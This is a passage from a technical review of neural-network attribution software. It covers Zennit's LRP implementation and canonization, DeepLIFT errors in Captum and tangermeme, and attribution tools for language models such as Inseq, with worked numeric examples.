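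1. Just before the layer runs, a hook inserts an identity function, which returns its input unchanged, and attaches a backward hook to it.
2. After the layer has run, another hook attaches to its output. During the backward pass, this one stores the relevance that arrives there.
3. PyTorch computes the layer's ordinary gradient as usual.
4. When the backward pass reaches the identity function, its hook discards this gradient. It applies the rule to the stored relevance and hands the result to the earlier layers.

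The user requests a gradient from PyTorch and receives an attribution. To add a rule, a programmer has to write only the fourth step.

The user also chooses how much relevance the output starts with. The example in an early version of *Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2021) starts with 1 for the chosen class instead of the class's score. This doesn't affect the pattern within a heatmap, because all later relevance is proportional to the starting value (*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, 2022). But if one image has a score of 20 and another a score of 5, starting both with 1 removes a fourfold difference between their attributions.

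**Composites** assign rules to layers. A composite is a function that receives a layer's type, name and position and returns a rule. One of the built-in composites, EpsilonGammaBox, assigns epsilon to fully connected layers, gamma to convolutional layers and the box rule to the first convolutional layer. The box rule is meant for pixels, which have a lowest value l and a highest value h. It replaces the contribution xᵢwᵢ by

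xᵢwᵢ − l·wᵢ⁺ − h·wᵢ⁻

where w⁻ is w if w is negative and 0 otherwise. This measures how much better the pixel is for the neuron than the worst value it could have had. In the example, with values from 0 to 4, the contributions are 3 and 2 and the relevance is (0.6, 0.4). The second input has a negative weight, but it gets credit for being 2 instead of 4. If the user sets the highest value to 2, the second input is already at its worst and the relevance becomes (1, 0). Users have to supply these limits themselves, and the right ones depend on how they have normalised the images.

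Composites also work with other gradient-based methods. SmoothGrad averages the gradients PyTorch returns for noisy copies of the input, so running it with a composite averages LRP attributions instead. Occlusion doesn't use gradients, so composites don't affect it.

**Canonizers** rewrite the network before Zennit attaches the rules, and Zennit undoes the changes afterwards. ResNets, a common family of image classifiers, need this because their blocks add a layer's input to its output, usually with a plain plus sign. A hook can't attach to the plus sign because it isn't a layer, so the ordinary gradient applies and passes the full relevance to both sides. If the two sides contribute 3 and 1 and the relevance is 4, each side receives 4 and the total doubles. ResNet-50 has 16 such additions in a row, so if the layers in between conserve relevance, the total grows by a factor of 2¹⁶, or 65,536.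 Zennit's canonizer replaces the plus sign with a layer that adds its inputs, so that a rule can divide the relevance into 3 and 1.

### Batch normalisation changes the answer

Batch normalisation causes a less obvious problem. After training, a batch normalisation layer only multiplies each value by a fixed number and adds another fixed number. Suppose the example neuron computes y = 3x₁ − x₂, and a batch normalisation layer after it computes z = −2y + 3. At the input (1, 2), y and z are both 1. The relevance of z is 1, and a library can treat the layer in three ways.

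It can pass the relevance through unchanged, so y receives 1. The z-plus rule then gives (1, 0), as before.

An implementation can treat batch normalisation as a separate linear layer. If that layer's only weight is −2, there is no positive contribution, and the z-plus rule divides zero by zero. With a small stabiliser in the denominator, the relevance becomes zero.

Or it can merge the two layers before applying any rule. Substituting the first formula into the second gives z = −6x₁ + 2x₂ + 3. Only x₂ has a positive weight now, so z-plus gives (0, 1).

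The network computes the same function in all three cases, but the first and third treatments attribute the output to different inputs. Setting x₁ to zero raises z from 1 to 7, while setting x₂ to zero lowers it to −3. So x₂ increases the output and x₁ reduces it, as the merged version indicates. The epsilon rule with ε near zero gives (−6, 4) both for the merged layer and for two separate linear layers, so merging is unnecessary for this rule. But if a library passes the relevance through unchanged, the epsilon rule gives (3, −2), with both signs wrong.

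Skipping batch normalisation layers used to be common. *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that some work at the time bypassed them, and that merging them with neighbouring layers gave better results in convolutional networks. Each study still chooses how to handle them. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) names two options, replacing batch normalisation with a small convolution or merging it with its neighbour, and uses the second.

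Merged layers also have a bias, which was 3 in the example, and software doesn't always treat it the same way. Alber's z-plus code for specific layer types adds the bias to the denominator, but his general version leaves it out. On the merged layer, the first gives x₂ a relevance of 4/7, and the second gives it 1.

How a library merges the layers depends on their order. When batch normalisation follows a linear layer, as in VGG and ResNet, Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, give the new weights and bias as

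w_new = s · w and b_new = s · (b − μ) + β

Here, w and b are the linear layer's weight and bias. The batch normalisation layer has a running mean μ, a shift β and a scale s, which is its learned weight divided by the running standard deviation. In the example, s = −2, μ = 0 and β = 3. If batch normalisation comes before a convolution that pads the image's edges, the new bias varies with position, which a standard convolutional layer can't represent.

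DenseNets are harder, because a ReLU stands between the batch normalisation and the next convolution. Pahde and colleagues swap the batch normalisation and the ReLU, and give the ReLU a threshold t, the input at which batch normalisation returns zero. But for negative scales, the printed formula compares the input y with −t instead of t. In the example, where t is 1.5, the new ReLU should leave y = 1 unchanged, so that batch normalisation still returns 1. The printed formula would instead return 1.5, which batch normalisation would turn into 0. A user can catch such mistakes by comparing the network's outputs before and after canonization, which must not change them.

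### The demand for implementation invariance

The disagreement between (1, 0) and (0, 1) violates implementation invariance, so it is a defect in the method by the standard of Sundararajan and colleagues.

Pahde and colleagues, some of whom helped to develop LRP, accept that LRP violates this requirement. They reply that it explains a network as a system of neurons that pass messages to each other, so the network's structure affects the result by design, and that canonization can overcome the problem. Anders and colleagues have moved towards the same position. In the 2021 version of their paper, they say only that some networks need rewriting before the rules apply, but in the 2026 version they call the difficulty a lack of implementation invariance and say that a canonical form generally solves it.

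The two halves of this reply don't fit together well. If the arrangement of layers is part of what the user wants to explain, merging them changes the subject. If only the function matters, all networks that compute the same function need the same canonical form, and existing canonizers don't achieve that. The two versions of the two-feature network used earlier make this clear:

f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)
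f = x₁ + x₂ − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

At (1, 1), the ReLU in the first version returns 0, so no relevance reaches the inputs and z-plus, again with a stabiliser to avoid dividing by zero, gives (0, 0). In the second version, x₁ and x₂ have positive weights and the ReLU has a negative weight, so z-plus gives (0.5, 0.5). Neither network contains batch normalisation, so merging it can't remove the difference.

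Canonization is still useful, because batch normalisation is very common and few people write the same network in two such different ways. But it is a set of repairs for common layers, and it doesn't prove that LRP depends only on the function a network computes. A study that uses LRP should report the rule for each layer and the canonizers as well as the name of the method. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) raised a separate criticism that canonization doesn't address. It found that LRP, Guided Backprop and most related methods failed a test based on randomising a network's weights.

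### Does canonization improve the heatmaps?

In 2019, Alber called it an open question how different ways of splitting a network affect explanations. Pahde and colleagues tested this with Zennit on four pretrained image classifiers and 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. They computed heatmaps with and without canonization and scored them on several metrics. They measured faithfulness by blurring image regions in order of attribution and averaging the fall in the output, so higher scores are better. They measured sensitivity by how much a heatmap changes when the input changes slightly, so lower scores are better. The table shows results for two composites. EpsilonPlus combines the epsilon and z-plus rules, and Alpha2Beta1 uses the alpha-beta rule.

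| Network | Faithfulness, EpsilonPlus | Faithfulness, Alpha2Beta1 | Sensitivity, EpsilonPlus |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.36 → 0.39 | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.19 → 0.21 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.14 → 0.15 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.28 → 0.30 | 0.29 → 0.20 | 0.12 → 0.21 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.26 → 0.33 | 0.25 → 0.33 | 0.63 → 0.19 |

Pahde and colleagues conclude that canonization is generally beneficial. The evidence is strong for DenseNet, where faithfulness rises clearly and sensitivity falls by more than two thirds. For VGG and ResNet, the gains in faithfulness are small or absent, and the scores have no margins of error. For EfficientNet, heatmaps become more sensitive, and those from the Alpha2Beta1 composite lose almost a third of their faithfulness. They attribute this to the composite, which they consider a poor choice for EfficientNets. But before canonization, Alpha2Beta1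 had the highest faithfulness of the three methods they tried on that network, so canonization itself may be part of the cause.

They also tried 2,592 settings of the gamma rule on a smaller VGG network, dividing the layers into four groups and testing six values of γ for each group, with and without canonization. Sensitivity depended mainly on γ in the layers closest to the input. High values there seemed to help on every metric, but the best combination across all layers differed for each metric. The best γ for faithfulness in these early layers also depended on whether the network was canonized. A researcher therefore needs to choose the rules and canonization together, and can identify the best LRP settings only for a particular metric.

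### From single heatmaps to whole datasets

Each heatmap explains one prediction, so inspecting a million of them by eye is impractical. Alber shows a simple way to automate the search. He computed LRP heatmaps for the ImageNet validation images and compared the attribution inside and outside the box around each labelled object. The "basketball" class had the lowest share of attribution inside the box. The heatmaps suggested that the network recognised the sports scene and made little use of the ball. It classified a picture of a basketball without such a scene as a ping-pong ball.

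This check works only if the dataset has boxes and the problem lies outside them. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) looks for groups of similar heatmaps instead. CoRelAy, a companion to Zennit, runs the analysis for one class at a time:

1. Shrink and normalise the heatmaps so that the software can compare them.
2. Connect each heatmap to its k nearest neighbours.
3. Compute the matrix L = D − A. The entry of A for two heatmaps is 1 if they are connected and 0 otherwise, and D lists the number of connections of each heatmap on its diagonal.
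4. Compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of L. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of separate groups.
5. Cluster the heatmaps by their entries in the eigenvectors, and draw them as points on a two-dimensional map.

For four heatmaps that form two connected pairs, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the number of zeros equals the number of groups. Real groups usually have some connections between them, so users look for several eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump. CoRelAy stores intermediate results, so users can change the number of clusters without recomputing the eigenvectors.

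ViRelAy displays the result in a web browser, where the user can select points on the map to see the corresponding images and heatmaps. Anders and colleagues demonstrate it on a classifier for Pascal VOC 2007, a set of labelled photographs. The map for "bird" is one uniform cloud, but the map for "horse" has several small clusters at the edge. The images in these clusters all have a copyright notice at the bottom, and the heatmaps show that the classifier relies on it. The example shows that the tools make this flaw easy to see, but researchers already knew about it, so it doesn't show that the tools would reveal an unknown flaw.

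The January 2026 article in *PLOS ONE* refers to version 1.0.0 of Zennit, while the 2021 version of the article refers to 0.5.1. The newer article explains the hooks in more detail and compares all three packages with alternatives. It also describes a controlled test of SpRAy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Anders and colleagues trained networks to tell two classes apart, with a 2-by-2-pixel grey square added to the corner of half of one class's training images. For comparison, they trained the same networks on clean images. They did this five times for each of ten pairs of classes.

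In the test images, the researchers put the square on the other class. Networks trained with squares were always less accurate on these images than networks trained without them, which confirms that they had learned to rely on the square. SpRAy was supposed to reveal this reliance through a higher tau score, which measures how cleanly a straight boundary separates the clusters. The score rose considerably for some pairs of classes, but not consistently, so a low score did not mean that a network was free of the planted flaw.

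## DeepLIFT in two libraries: an error without a warning

DeepLIFT, like LRP, changes the backward pass, so a library has to recognise every layer that needs special treatment. When Captum didn't recognise a nonlinear layer, it used the ordinary gradient there and returned a wrong attribution without a warning. The error was easy to detect because DeepLIFT's attributions should satisfy completeness, but Captum returns the convergence delta, which measures departures from completeness, only on request.

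### The rule

Shrikumar and colleagues published DeepLIFT in 2017. The method compares every value inside the network with the value at a baseline, and for each step it computes a multiplier:

multiplier = (output − output at the baseline) / (input − input at the baseline)

Multipliers obey the chain rule, as Captum's *attribution algorithms* page explains, so software can combine them layer by layer as it combines derivatives. In a linear layer the multiplier equals the derivative, so only nonlinear steps need the new formula. A feature's attribution is its total multiplier times xᵢ − x′ᵢ.

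In the same two-feature network, f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), the value entering the ReLU is 1 at the baseline (0, 0) and −1 at the input (1, 1), a change of −2. The ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0, a change of −1, so its multiplier is 0.5. Each feature changes by 1, and the minus signs before the ReLU and before each feature cancel, so the attribution is (0.5, 0.5). Integrated Gradients gave the same answer, but DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass.

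If the software doesn't recognise the ReLU, it uses the ordinary slope at −1, which is zero. It then computes gradient times input instead of DeepLIFT, and the resulting attribution, (0, 0), misses completeness by 1.

Captum implements this version of DeepLIFT, the Rescale rule, but not a second version, RevealCancel. DeepLIFT/SHAP repeats the calculation for several baselines and averages the attributions to approximate SHAP values.

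DeepLIFT, unlike Integrated Gradients, has no steps over which to converge, and tangermeme's *Tutorial A3* calls the name "convergence delta" confusing. The delta should be zero apart from rounding error.

### How the software finds nonlinear layers

Captum runs the input and the baseline through the network as one batch. Hooks store the values that enter and leave each nonlinear layer, then replace the gradient with the multiplier during the backward pass. Captum chooses which layers get hooks by looking up their types in a dictionary in its source code, which lists twelve types, including ReLU, sigmoid, softmax and max pooling. A layer of any other type keeps its ordinary gradient, which is right for linear layers but usually wrong for nonlinear ones. The type has to match exactly, so a programmer's own variant of ReLU isn't treated as a ReLU.

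tangermeme is a library for analysing neural networks that read DNA. Its developer based its DeepLIFT/SHAP code on Captum's and kept the dictionary, but made two changes that matter here. Users can add layer types through an argument called `additional_nonlinear_ops`. And tangermeme computes the deltas on every run and prints a warning if they exceed a threshold, which is 0.001 by default according to tangermeme's *deep lift shap* page.

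### The count output, and a false alarm

The developer compared the two libraries in tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*. He has a stake in the result, but he includes all the code and numbers.

The test network is a BPNet model, a convolutional network trained to predict where the protein GATA2 binds to DNA. It reads 2,114 letters, each encoded as four numbers, of which one is 1 and the rest are 0. Its count output predicts the total signal in a region, on a log scale, and its profile output predicts how that signal is distributed over 1,000 positions. The middle of the input was AGATAAG, a pattern (or motif) that GATA2 binds strongly, and the rest was random. Both libraries received the same 20 baselines, which were shuffled copies of the input that kept the frequency of each pair of neighbouring letters.

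The two libraries' attributions matched on the count output, and the deltas in both were at most about 0.0000002. The match alone would be weak evidence that the attributions are correct, since one program is derived from the other and could share its bugs, but the small deltas are better evidence.

Captum's first deltas looked poor, though, at −2.3 to −3.8, because of a correction that is common in genomics. Only one letter can occupy a position, so putting an A there also removes the baseline's letter. Suppose the multipliers for A, C, G and T at one position are 0.3, 0.1, −0.2 and 0, the sequence has an A and the baseline has a G. The change from G to A contributes 0.3 − (−0.2) = 0.5. The correction computes this difference for all four letters, which gives 0.5, 0.3, 0 and 0.2, and a later step keeps only the value for the letter in the sequence. Captum computes the delta after the correction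 but before that later step, so it adds up all four values, gets 1.0 instead of 0.5, and reports a delta of 0.5 even though the attribution is correct.

Captum's documentation does say that the delta isn't guaranteed when the user supplies such a function. tangermeme avoids the problem by computing the delta first. The simplest remedy in Captum is to run it again without the correction, which brought the deltas back to rounding error in this test.

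Calculating the deltas by hand is difficult because Captum averages over the baselines before returning results, while completeness holds for each baseline separately. The developer got around this by passing 20 copies of the same baseline, since Captum's `DeepLiftShap` does not run with only one.

### The profile output, and a real error

An explanation method needs a single number to explain, and the profile output has 1,000. The developer reduced them to one with a small custom layer that computes

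Σ lᵢ · pᵢ

where lᵢ is the raw score at position i and pᵢ is the probability that softmax derives from the scores. The product is nonlinear because lᵢ and pᵢ both change with the input. The layer wasn't in either library's dictionary, so both used the ordinary gradient for the multiplication.

The attributions then missed completeness by 0.66 to 1.40, depending on the baseline. tangermeme printed a warning with these numbers. Captum returned what looked like the same wrong map and printed only a notice about setting hooks, which it also prints on successful runs.

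The developer's first attempt to register the layer failed. The multiplier formula works element by element, so a layer needs as many outputs as inputs, but this one turned 1,000 numbers into one, and tangermeme stopped with an error. He then registered only the part that multiplies each score by its probability and left the sum outside, where the ordinary gradient is correct. This brought the deltas below 0.000001. The same fix worked in Captum, but the only way he found to apply it was to edit a dictionary deep inside the package.

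The strong motif, AGATAAG, stood out in both maps, though its scores were lower in the corrected one. The developer then shortened the motif to GATAA, which binds more weakly. The uncorrected map still highlighted it, but it disappeared from the corrected map, and the network's predicted profile for that sequence was nearly flat. A biologist with the uncorrected map would have concluded that the network predicts noticeable binding at this site.

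This example uses one model and one random background sequence, and the developer judged the maps by eye. It shows that the error can change a conclusion, but not how often it has. The developer believes that missing warnings have "almost certainly" led to wrong attributions in earlier work, which is plausible, but he doesn't identify any affected study.

### What has changed in Captum

Earlier versions of Captum relied on hooks, which work on layers but miss plain function calls. They would have produced (0, 0) for the two-feature network if its programmer had written the ReLU as a function call. Captum's source code as of June 2026 also handles a list of such calls by intercepting them while the network runs. The list includes the common activation functions, squares, exponentials, multiplication, division, maximum and minimum, matrix multiplication and softmax.

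For a product ab in which both factors differ from their baseline values a′ and b′, Captum now uses

contribution of a = ½(a − a′)(b + b′)
contribution of b = ½(b − b′)(a + a′)

These add up to ab − a′b′. With a = 3, b = 2, a′ = 1 and b′ = 0, the contributions are 2 and 4, and the product rises by 6. The ordinary gradient would give 4 and 6, for a total of 10, which is 4 too high. A comment in the code credits the formula to DeepExplainer, the DeepLIFT implementation in the SHAP library.

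BPNet's custom layer multiplies a score by a probability, so this rule should repair it without registration. The formulas give the same multipliers as the developer's manual fix. Rerunning his comparison would test this.

The published source code has no version number, so it doesn't show whether version 0.9.0, from April 2026, includes the change. Users can check by searching their copy of `deep_lift.py` for the new component, `_DeepLiftTensorOpMode`.

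Operations outside the list still get wrong attributions without a warning. Captum covers squares but not cubes, for example. For f(x) = x³ at x = 1 with baseline 0, a network that calls `x.pow(3)` gets an attribution of 3, although the output rises by only 1. If the programmer writes `x * x * x`, the product rule applies and the attribution is 1. Captum also doesn't cover layer normalisation or the SiLU activation, both common in recent networks. It gives no warning for PyTorch's built-in LSTM and GRU layers either, although according to its documentation it can't reach the nonlinear steps inside them.

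Reusing a layer in Captum at least causes an error. Programmers often create one ReLU and call it in several places, but Captum stores only one set of values per layer and deletes it after use. When the backward pass reaches the same ReLU again, the values are gone, so Captum stops with an instruction to use a separate layer for each call.

SHAP's DeepExplainer has a different kind of warning, shown with TensorFlow versions above 2.4.0, that some networks may not be supported. This warning depends on the installed version, so it doesn't indicate whether a particular attribution is right.

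### Rounding error or missing rule?

Even a correct implementation rarely gives a delta of exactly zero, because computers round numbers. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 afterwards gives 0, but subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. Graphics processors add numbers in a different order from ordinary processors. The developer suspects this is why their deltas are larger, though he isn't sure of the details.

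The table gives the absolute deltas he printed for BPNet and Beluga, another DNA model. For the last row, he deliberately replaced the ReLU rule with the ordinary gradient.

| Model and output | Processor | Precision | All rules applied? | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPNet, count | ordinary | 32-bit | yes | up to 0.0000002 |
| BPNet, count | graphics | 32-bit | yes | 0.000005 to 0.00009 |
| BPNet, count | either | 64-bit | yes | below 10⁻¹⁵ |
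| BPNet, profile | ordinary | 32-bit | no | 0.66 to 1.40 |
| Beluga, JunD binding | graphics | 32-bit | yes | 0.00002 to 0.0005 |
| Beluga, JunD binding | graphics | 32-bit | no | 1.8 to 12.1 |

The developer's rule of thumb is that a missing rule routinely gives deltas above 0.01, while rounding gives 0.001 or less. In doubtful cases, he recommends rerunning a few examples on a CPU. Switching to 64-bit numbers also works but takes longer. If the delta then shrinks by several orders of magnitude, rounding was the cause.

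A fixed threshold does not scale with the size of the output. According to tangermeme's tutorial, a delta of 0.0001 hardly matters when predictions exceed 0.1, but a delta of 0.00001 matters when predictions are as small as the delta. If the output changes by only 0.0005, an attribution of all zeros would pass tangermeme's default test.

Captum's introduction shows 20 DeepLIFT/SHAP deltas of up to 0.029 for a network with three hidden neurons. The largest is about 1% of the change in output, but the network consists of linear layers and a ReLU, so the deltas should be no larger than rounding error. Sixteen of the 20 would trigger tangermeme's warning, and the introduction doesn't explain them. It also suggests averaging the deltas for each input, which is risky because errors of +1 and −1 average to zero. Taking absolute values first avoids this.

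The pattern of the deltas can help identify the cause. The missing division in Alber's Integrated Gradients code makes every attribution too large by the same factor, so going from 32 steps to 64 would double the attributions and move the delta further from zero. A missing DeepLIFT rule can distort the attributions of some features and not others, so rescaling the map by a constant doesn't repair it.

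### Errors that leave the total intact

Completeness constrains only the sum. On the two-feature network, (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (5, −4) all pass.

Captum's two treatments of softmax show how this can happen in real code. If two scores are (1, −1) at the input and (0, 0) at the baseline, the probability of the first class rises from 0.5 to 0.881. When the network uses a softmax layer, the older rule credits each probability's change to its own score, which gives (0.381, 0). When the programmer calls softmax as a function, the June 2026 code first subtracts the larger score from both, as software usually does to avoid very large numbers. The scores become (0, −2), so the first no longer differs from its baseline and the attribution is (0, 0.381). Integrated Gradients would split the credit equally, and all three attributions have a delta of zero.

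A bug in the max-pooling rule may have been invisible for a similar reason. A user reported to Captum that after a change between versions 0.5.0 and 0.6.0, the rule used only the first entry of a gradient instead of all of it. The June 2026 code uses the whole gradient, and only for values that are the same at the input and the baseline. If version 0.6.0 also used the gradient only for such values, the delta couldn't have revealed the bug. Suppose h = x₁ − x₂ feeds into the pooling layer, with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0). Then h is 0 both times, and a wrong multiplier c adds c to the attribution of x₁ and −c to that of x₂, which leaves their sum unchanged.

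Rounding can cause the same kind of hidden error. When the change in a step's input is tiny, the multiplier is one rounding error divided by another, so libraries switch to the ordinary gradient below a cutoff. The cutoff is 10⁻⁶ in tangermeme and 10⁻¹⁰ in Captum. Captum's cutoff is far below the rounding error of most 32-bit values. Its `DeepLift` class has an option to raise the cutoff, but `DeepLiftShap` doesn't.

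Software with a missing rule can also pass the test on some inputs. At (0.25, 0.25), the ReLU in the two-feature network is active at both the input and the baseline, so the ordinary gradient gives the correct (0.25, 0.25). The same software fails at (1, 1). Passing on one input therefore doesn't show that the software handles the network correctly, so the check has to run on every input that a study explains.

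The delta also doesn't help with choosing a baseline. Letters that match a single shuffled baseline get zero attribution even inside a motif, just as black pixels do under a black baseline. In tangermeme's tutorial, the maps stabilized as the number of shuffles rose from 1 to 50. An all-zero baseline is another option. The developer doesn't think anyone knows which baseline is best, partly because there is no clear way to evaluate them.

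## Libraries for explaining language models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It then adds one token to the text and repeats the process, so there is no single score to explain. Explaining a classifier's prediction takes one score per input feature, but as Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023) point out in *Inseq*, explaining generated text takes a table with a score for every pair of input token and generated token. The table gains a row at every step because the tokens generated so far are also inputs.

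The user must also choose which probability to explain, what to substitute for a removed word, and how to combine the scores of word pieces, or else accept the library's defaults.

### One prompt, two questions

Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2024), in *Democratizing Advanced Attribution Analyses of Generative Language Models with the Inseq Toolkit*, use the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which a model might continue with "barking". A user can explain the probability of "barking", or the difference between that probability and the probability of an alternative such as "crying". The probability of "barking" depends partly on grammar, because "from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing". Both words fit the grammar, so the difference between their probabilities should come from "dog". Sarti and colleagues credit the second, contrastive approach to Yin and Neubig.

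Some invented numbers show how it works. Suppose "barking" has probability 0.30 and "crying" 0.02. Without "from" both become ten times less likely, at 0.03 and 0.002. Without "dog" both have probability 0.03. Occlusion then gives these scores:

| Target | Score of "from" | Score of "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| probability of "barking" | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| log probability of "barking" | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| difference in probability | 0.25 | 0.28 |
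| difference in log probability | 0 | 2.71 |

Only the last row separates meaning from grammar. Removing "from" shrinks both probabilities by the same factor, so their difference shrinks but their ratio stays the same. Inseq, the library by Sarti and colleagues, offers contrasts in both probabilities and logits (the raw scores before softmax). A difference in logits is the better choice for this question because it equals a difference in log probabilities, which depends only on the ratio.

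Captum's support for contrasts is less clear. Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023) write in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* that users can supply their own function of the output. But Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes* lists only the log probability (the default) and the probability, and a comment in Captum's source code marks custom targets as still to do. Feature ablation, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients are all linear in the function they explain, so with these methods users can get a contrast by running the method once for each word and subtracting the scores.

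All of this requires access to probabilities. For models that return only text, *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses "scalarizers", functions that turn a generated text into a number. Its method also starts with large units of the prompt and moves to smaller ones, which reduces the number of queries needed for long inputs.

### Explaining a whole answer

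For an answer of several tokens, Captum adds up the log probabilities of the tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it. If the user gives no answer, the model generates one of up to 25 tokens, so the explanation may cover only the beginning of a long reply. Miglani and colleagues call this answer the most likely sequence, but with the default settings the model picks the most likely token at each step, which doesn't always produce the most likely sequence. For example, the first token might be A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and their best continuations might have probabilities 0.5 and 0.9. The model would then pick A and generate a sequence with probability 0.30, even though the best sequence starting with B has probability 0.36.

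A sum over the answer can hide large effects. Miglani and colleagues gave a model the prompt "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include" and explained the answer "playing golf, hiking, and cooking." They used sampled Shapley values. The last column and the last row of this table are additions of their numbers:

| Feature | Golfing | Hiking | Cooking | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
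| Dave | 0.47 | −0.26 | −0.45 | −0.25 |
| Palm Coast | 1.08 | −0.88 | −0.27 | −0.07 |
| FL | 0.61 | −0.36 | −0.35 | −0.11 |
| lawyer | 0.76 | −0.20 | 0.03 | 0.59 |
| His | 0.22 | −0.07 | −0.26 | −0.10 |
| Total | 3.13 | −1.76 | −1.30 | 0.07 |

The paper describes the scores as effects on the probability, but one feature scores 1.08 and a probability cannot rise by more than 1, so they must be effects on the log probability. By completeness, the full description then makes golf about 23 times as likely as a typical baseline description does (e^3.13 ≈ 23). For the three hobbies together, the change is close to zero, and "Palm Coast", the strongest evidence for golf, gets a slightly negative score, so someone who looked only at the scores for the whole answer would miss the effect on golf.

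Miglani and colleagues point to a possible gender bias, since "Dave" and "His" make the model more likely to output golf and less likely to output cooking. But the score for "Dave" is relative to a sample of common first names, so it depends on which names are in the sample. And the cooking column measures how likely cooking is after the model has already listed golf and hiking, which isn't the same as how strongly the model associates men with cooking.

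Captum's LIME and Kernel SHAP return only a score for the whole answer. Its other methods that remove parts of the prompt also return a score for each output token.

### What stands in for an absent word

Grey is at least a colour, but text has no obvious neutral word. The libraries solve this in different ways:

| Library and input | Default replacement |
|---|---|
| Captum, individual tokens | token number 0 |
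| Captum, template with blanks | empty string |
| Inseq | "unknown" token, or the padding token if there is none |

Captum's *Utilities* page explains that token 0 is commonly the "unknown" token. But in GPT-2's vocabulary it is the exclamation mark, so removing "dog" with the default setting produces "Can you stop the! from". Using an empty string instead avoids the stray symbol but leaves a broken sentence and shifts every later word to an earlier position.

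Inseq's default baseline can also cause problems when a model has neither an unknown token nor a padding token. In that case, its source code uses the end-of-text token. Models usually see this token between unrelated documents during training, so replacing a word with it may also weaken the influence of the words before it. A user called JanAthmer asked in Inseq's forum how to set a different baseline, and was told that Inseq didn't support this but that a line of the source code could be edited instead.

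Captum's templates let the user choose realistic replacements for words in the prompt. In another example with the same prompt, "Dave" becomes "Sarah" and "Palm Coast" becomes "Seattle". Miglani and colleagues recommend this because a model's output on unnatural text may be a poor guide to how it treats ordinary text. Users can also supply a list of names to sample from, and they can group features to replace them together and give them a joint score. Grouping the city and state, for example, avoids putting Seattle in Florida.

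However, the explanation shows only what difference "Dave" makes compared with "Sarah". It leaves out any influence that the two names share, such as signalling that the sentence is about a person. ReAGent, a method in Inseq, automates the search for replacements by using a language model to generate plausible alternatives.

### From word pieces to words

Gradient-based methods work on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, because token IDs are integers with no meaningful values between them. The methods return one score for each number in an embedding, so a library has to combine these into one score per token.

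Captum adds up the scores within each token. Inseq takes the square root of the sum of their squares (the L2 norm) and then rescales the results so that all scores at one step sum to 1. As with the three colour values of a pixel, this choice can reverse the order in which tokens are ranked. For two tokens with the scores (3, −4) and (1, 1), Captum returns −1 and 2, and Inseq returns 0.78 and 0.22.

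Inseq adopted this default in version 0.3.3. According to *Recent Releases of inseq*, Ecosyste.ms' copy of the release notes, it did so because other researchers had found that the L2 norm gave faithful scores on transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. But the norm is never negative, so an Inseq map for Integrated Gradients doesn't show which words lowered the probability. The completeness check is also impossible, because the scores sum to 1 whatever the model's output.

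The next step is to merge tokens into words. Inseq's example is "Explanation", which a tokenizer might split into "Expl" and "anation". Adding the tokens' scores preserves the total, unlike taking their average or maximum, but can favour words with many tokens. For methods that remove features, merging scores afterwards also differs from removing the whole word. If either half of a word is enough for the model to recognise it, each half gets a score of zero and so does their sum, as when occlusion gave (0, 0) for the two-feature network. Captum avoids this if the user defines the word as one feature from the start.

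### What Inseq and Captum do with earlier output

Both libraries hold the answer fixed while they explain it. Inseq first lets the model generate text, or takes an answer from the user, and then explains it token by token. In one example by Sarti and colleagues, the model continues the prompt "To innovate one should" with "think outside the box". The word "innovate" matters most at the start of the idiom, when the model is only moderately confident. After that, importance shifts to the earlier words of the idiom.

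Captum reports scores only for the prompt. For gradient times activation, its code also computes scores for earlier output tokens but discards them. An explanation of "box" would therefore leave out the earlier output "think outside the", which is most of the evidence. Neither library traces the indirect route, in which "innovate" causes "think" and "think" causes "box", so a low score for "innovate" at "box" doesn't mean the model would have written "box" without it.

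Inseq can also test whether a model uses the documents in its prompt. It compares the output distribution with and without the documents, selects the generated tokens that change most, and attributes those tokens to the context. In a demonstration by Sarti and colleagues, the documents had little influence on a model's answer to a question, which suggested that the model had memorised the answer. When they removed the documents, the model still answered correctly. This second test is good practice because it doesn't depend on attribution.

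Sarti and colleagues' study of translation bias is less convincing. Turkish has one pronoun, "o", for "he" and "she". They translated "O bir …" with 49 occupations and got "she" only five times. They then compared attribution scores with the share of women in each occupation in US labour statistics. In the non-contrastive setting, the occupation word's score correlated with how far the occupation was from an even gender split when they used gradients (0.25) or gradient times input (0.22), but not significantly when they used Integrated Gradients (0.09). They also contrasted "she" with "he" and concluded that the results support contrastive methods. But the strong correlation in that setting, 0.44 in absolute value, was for the pronoun's probability, which can be computed without an explanation method. The occupation word's contrastive scores did not correlate significantly with the labour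 statistics under any of the three methods.

Captum has changed more than Inseq since these papers were published. Captum 0.8.0 added two gradient-based methods for language models and began storing intermediate results to speed up methods that remove features (Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum*). In June 2026, the newest Inseq version listed on Ecosyste.ms was 0.6.0, then about two years old.

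### LRP for transformers

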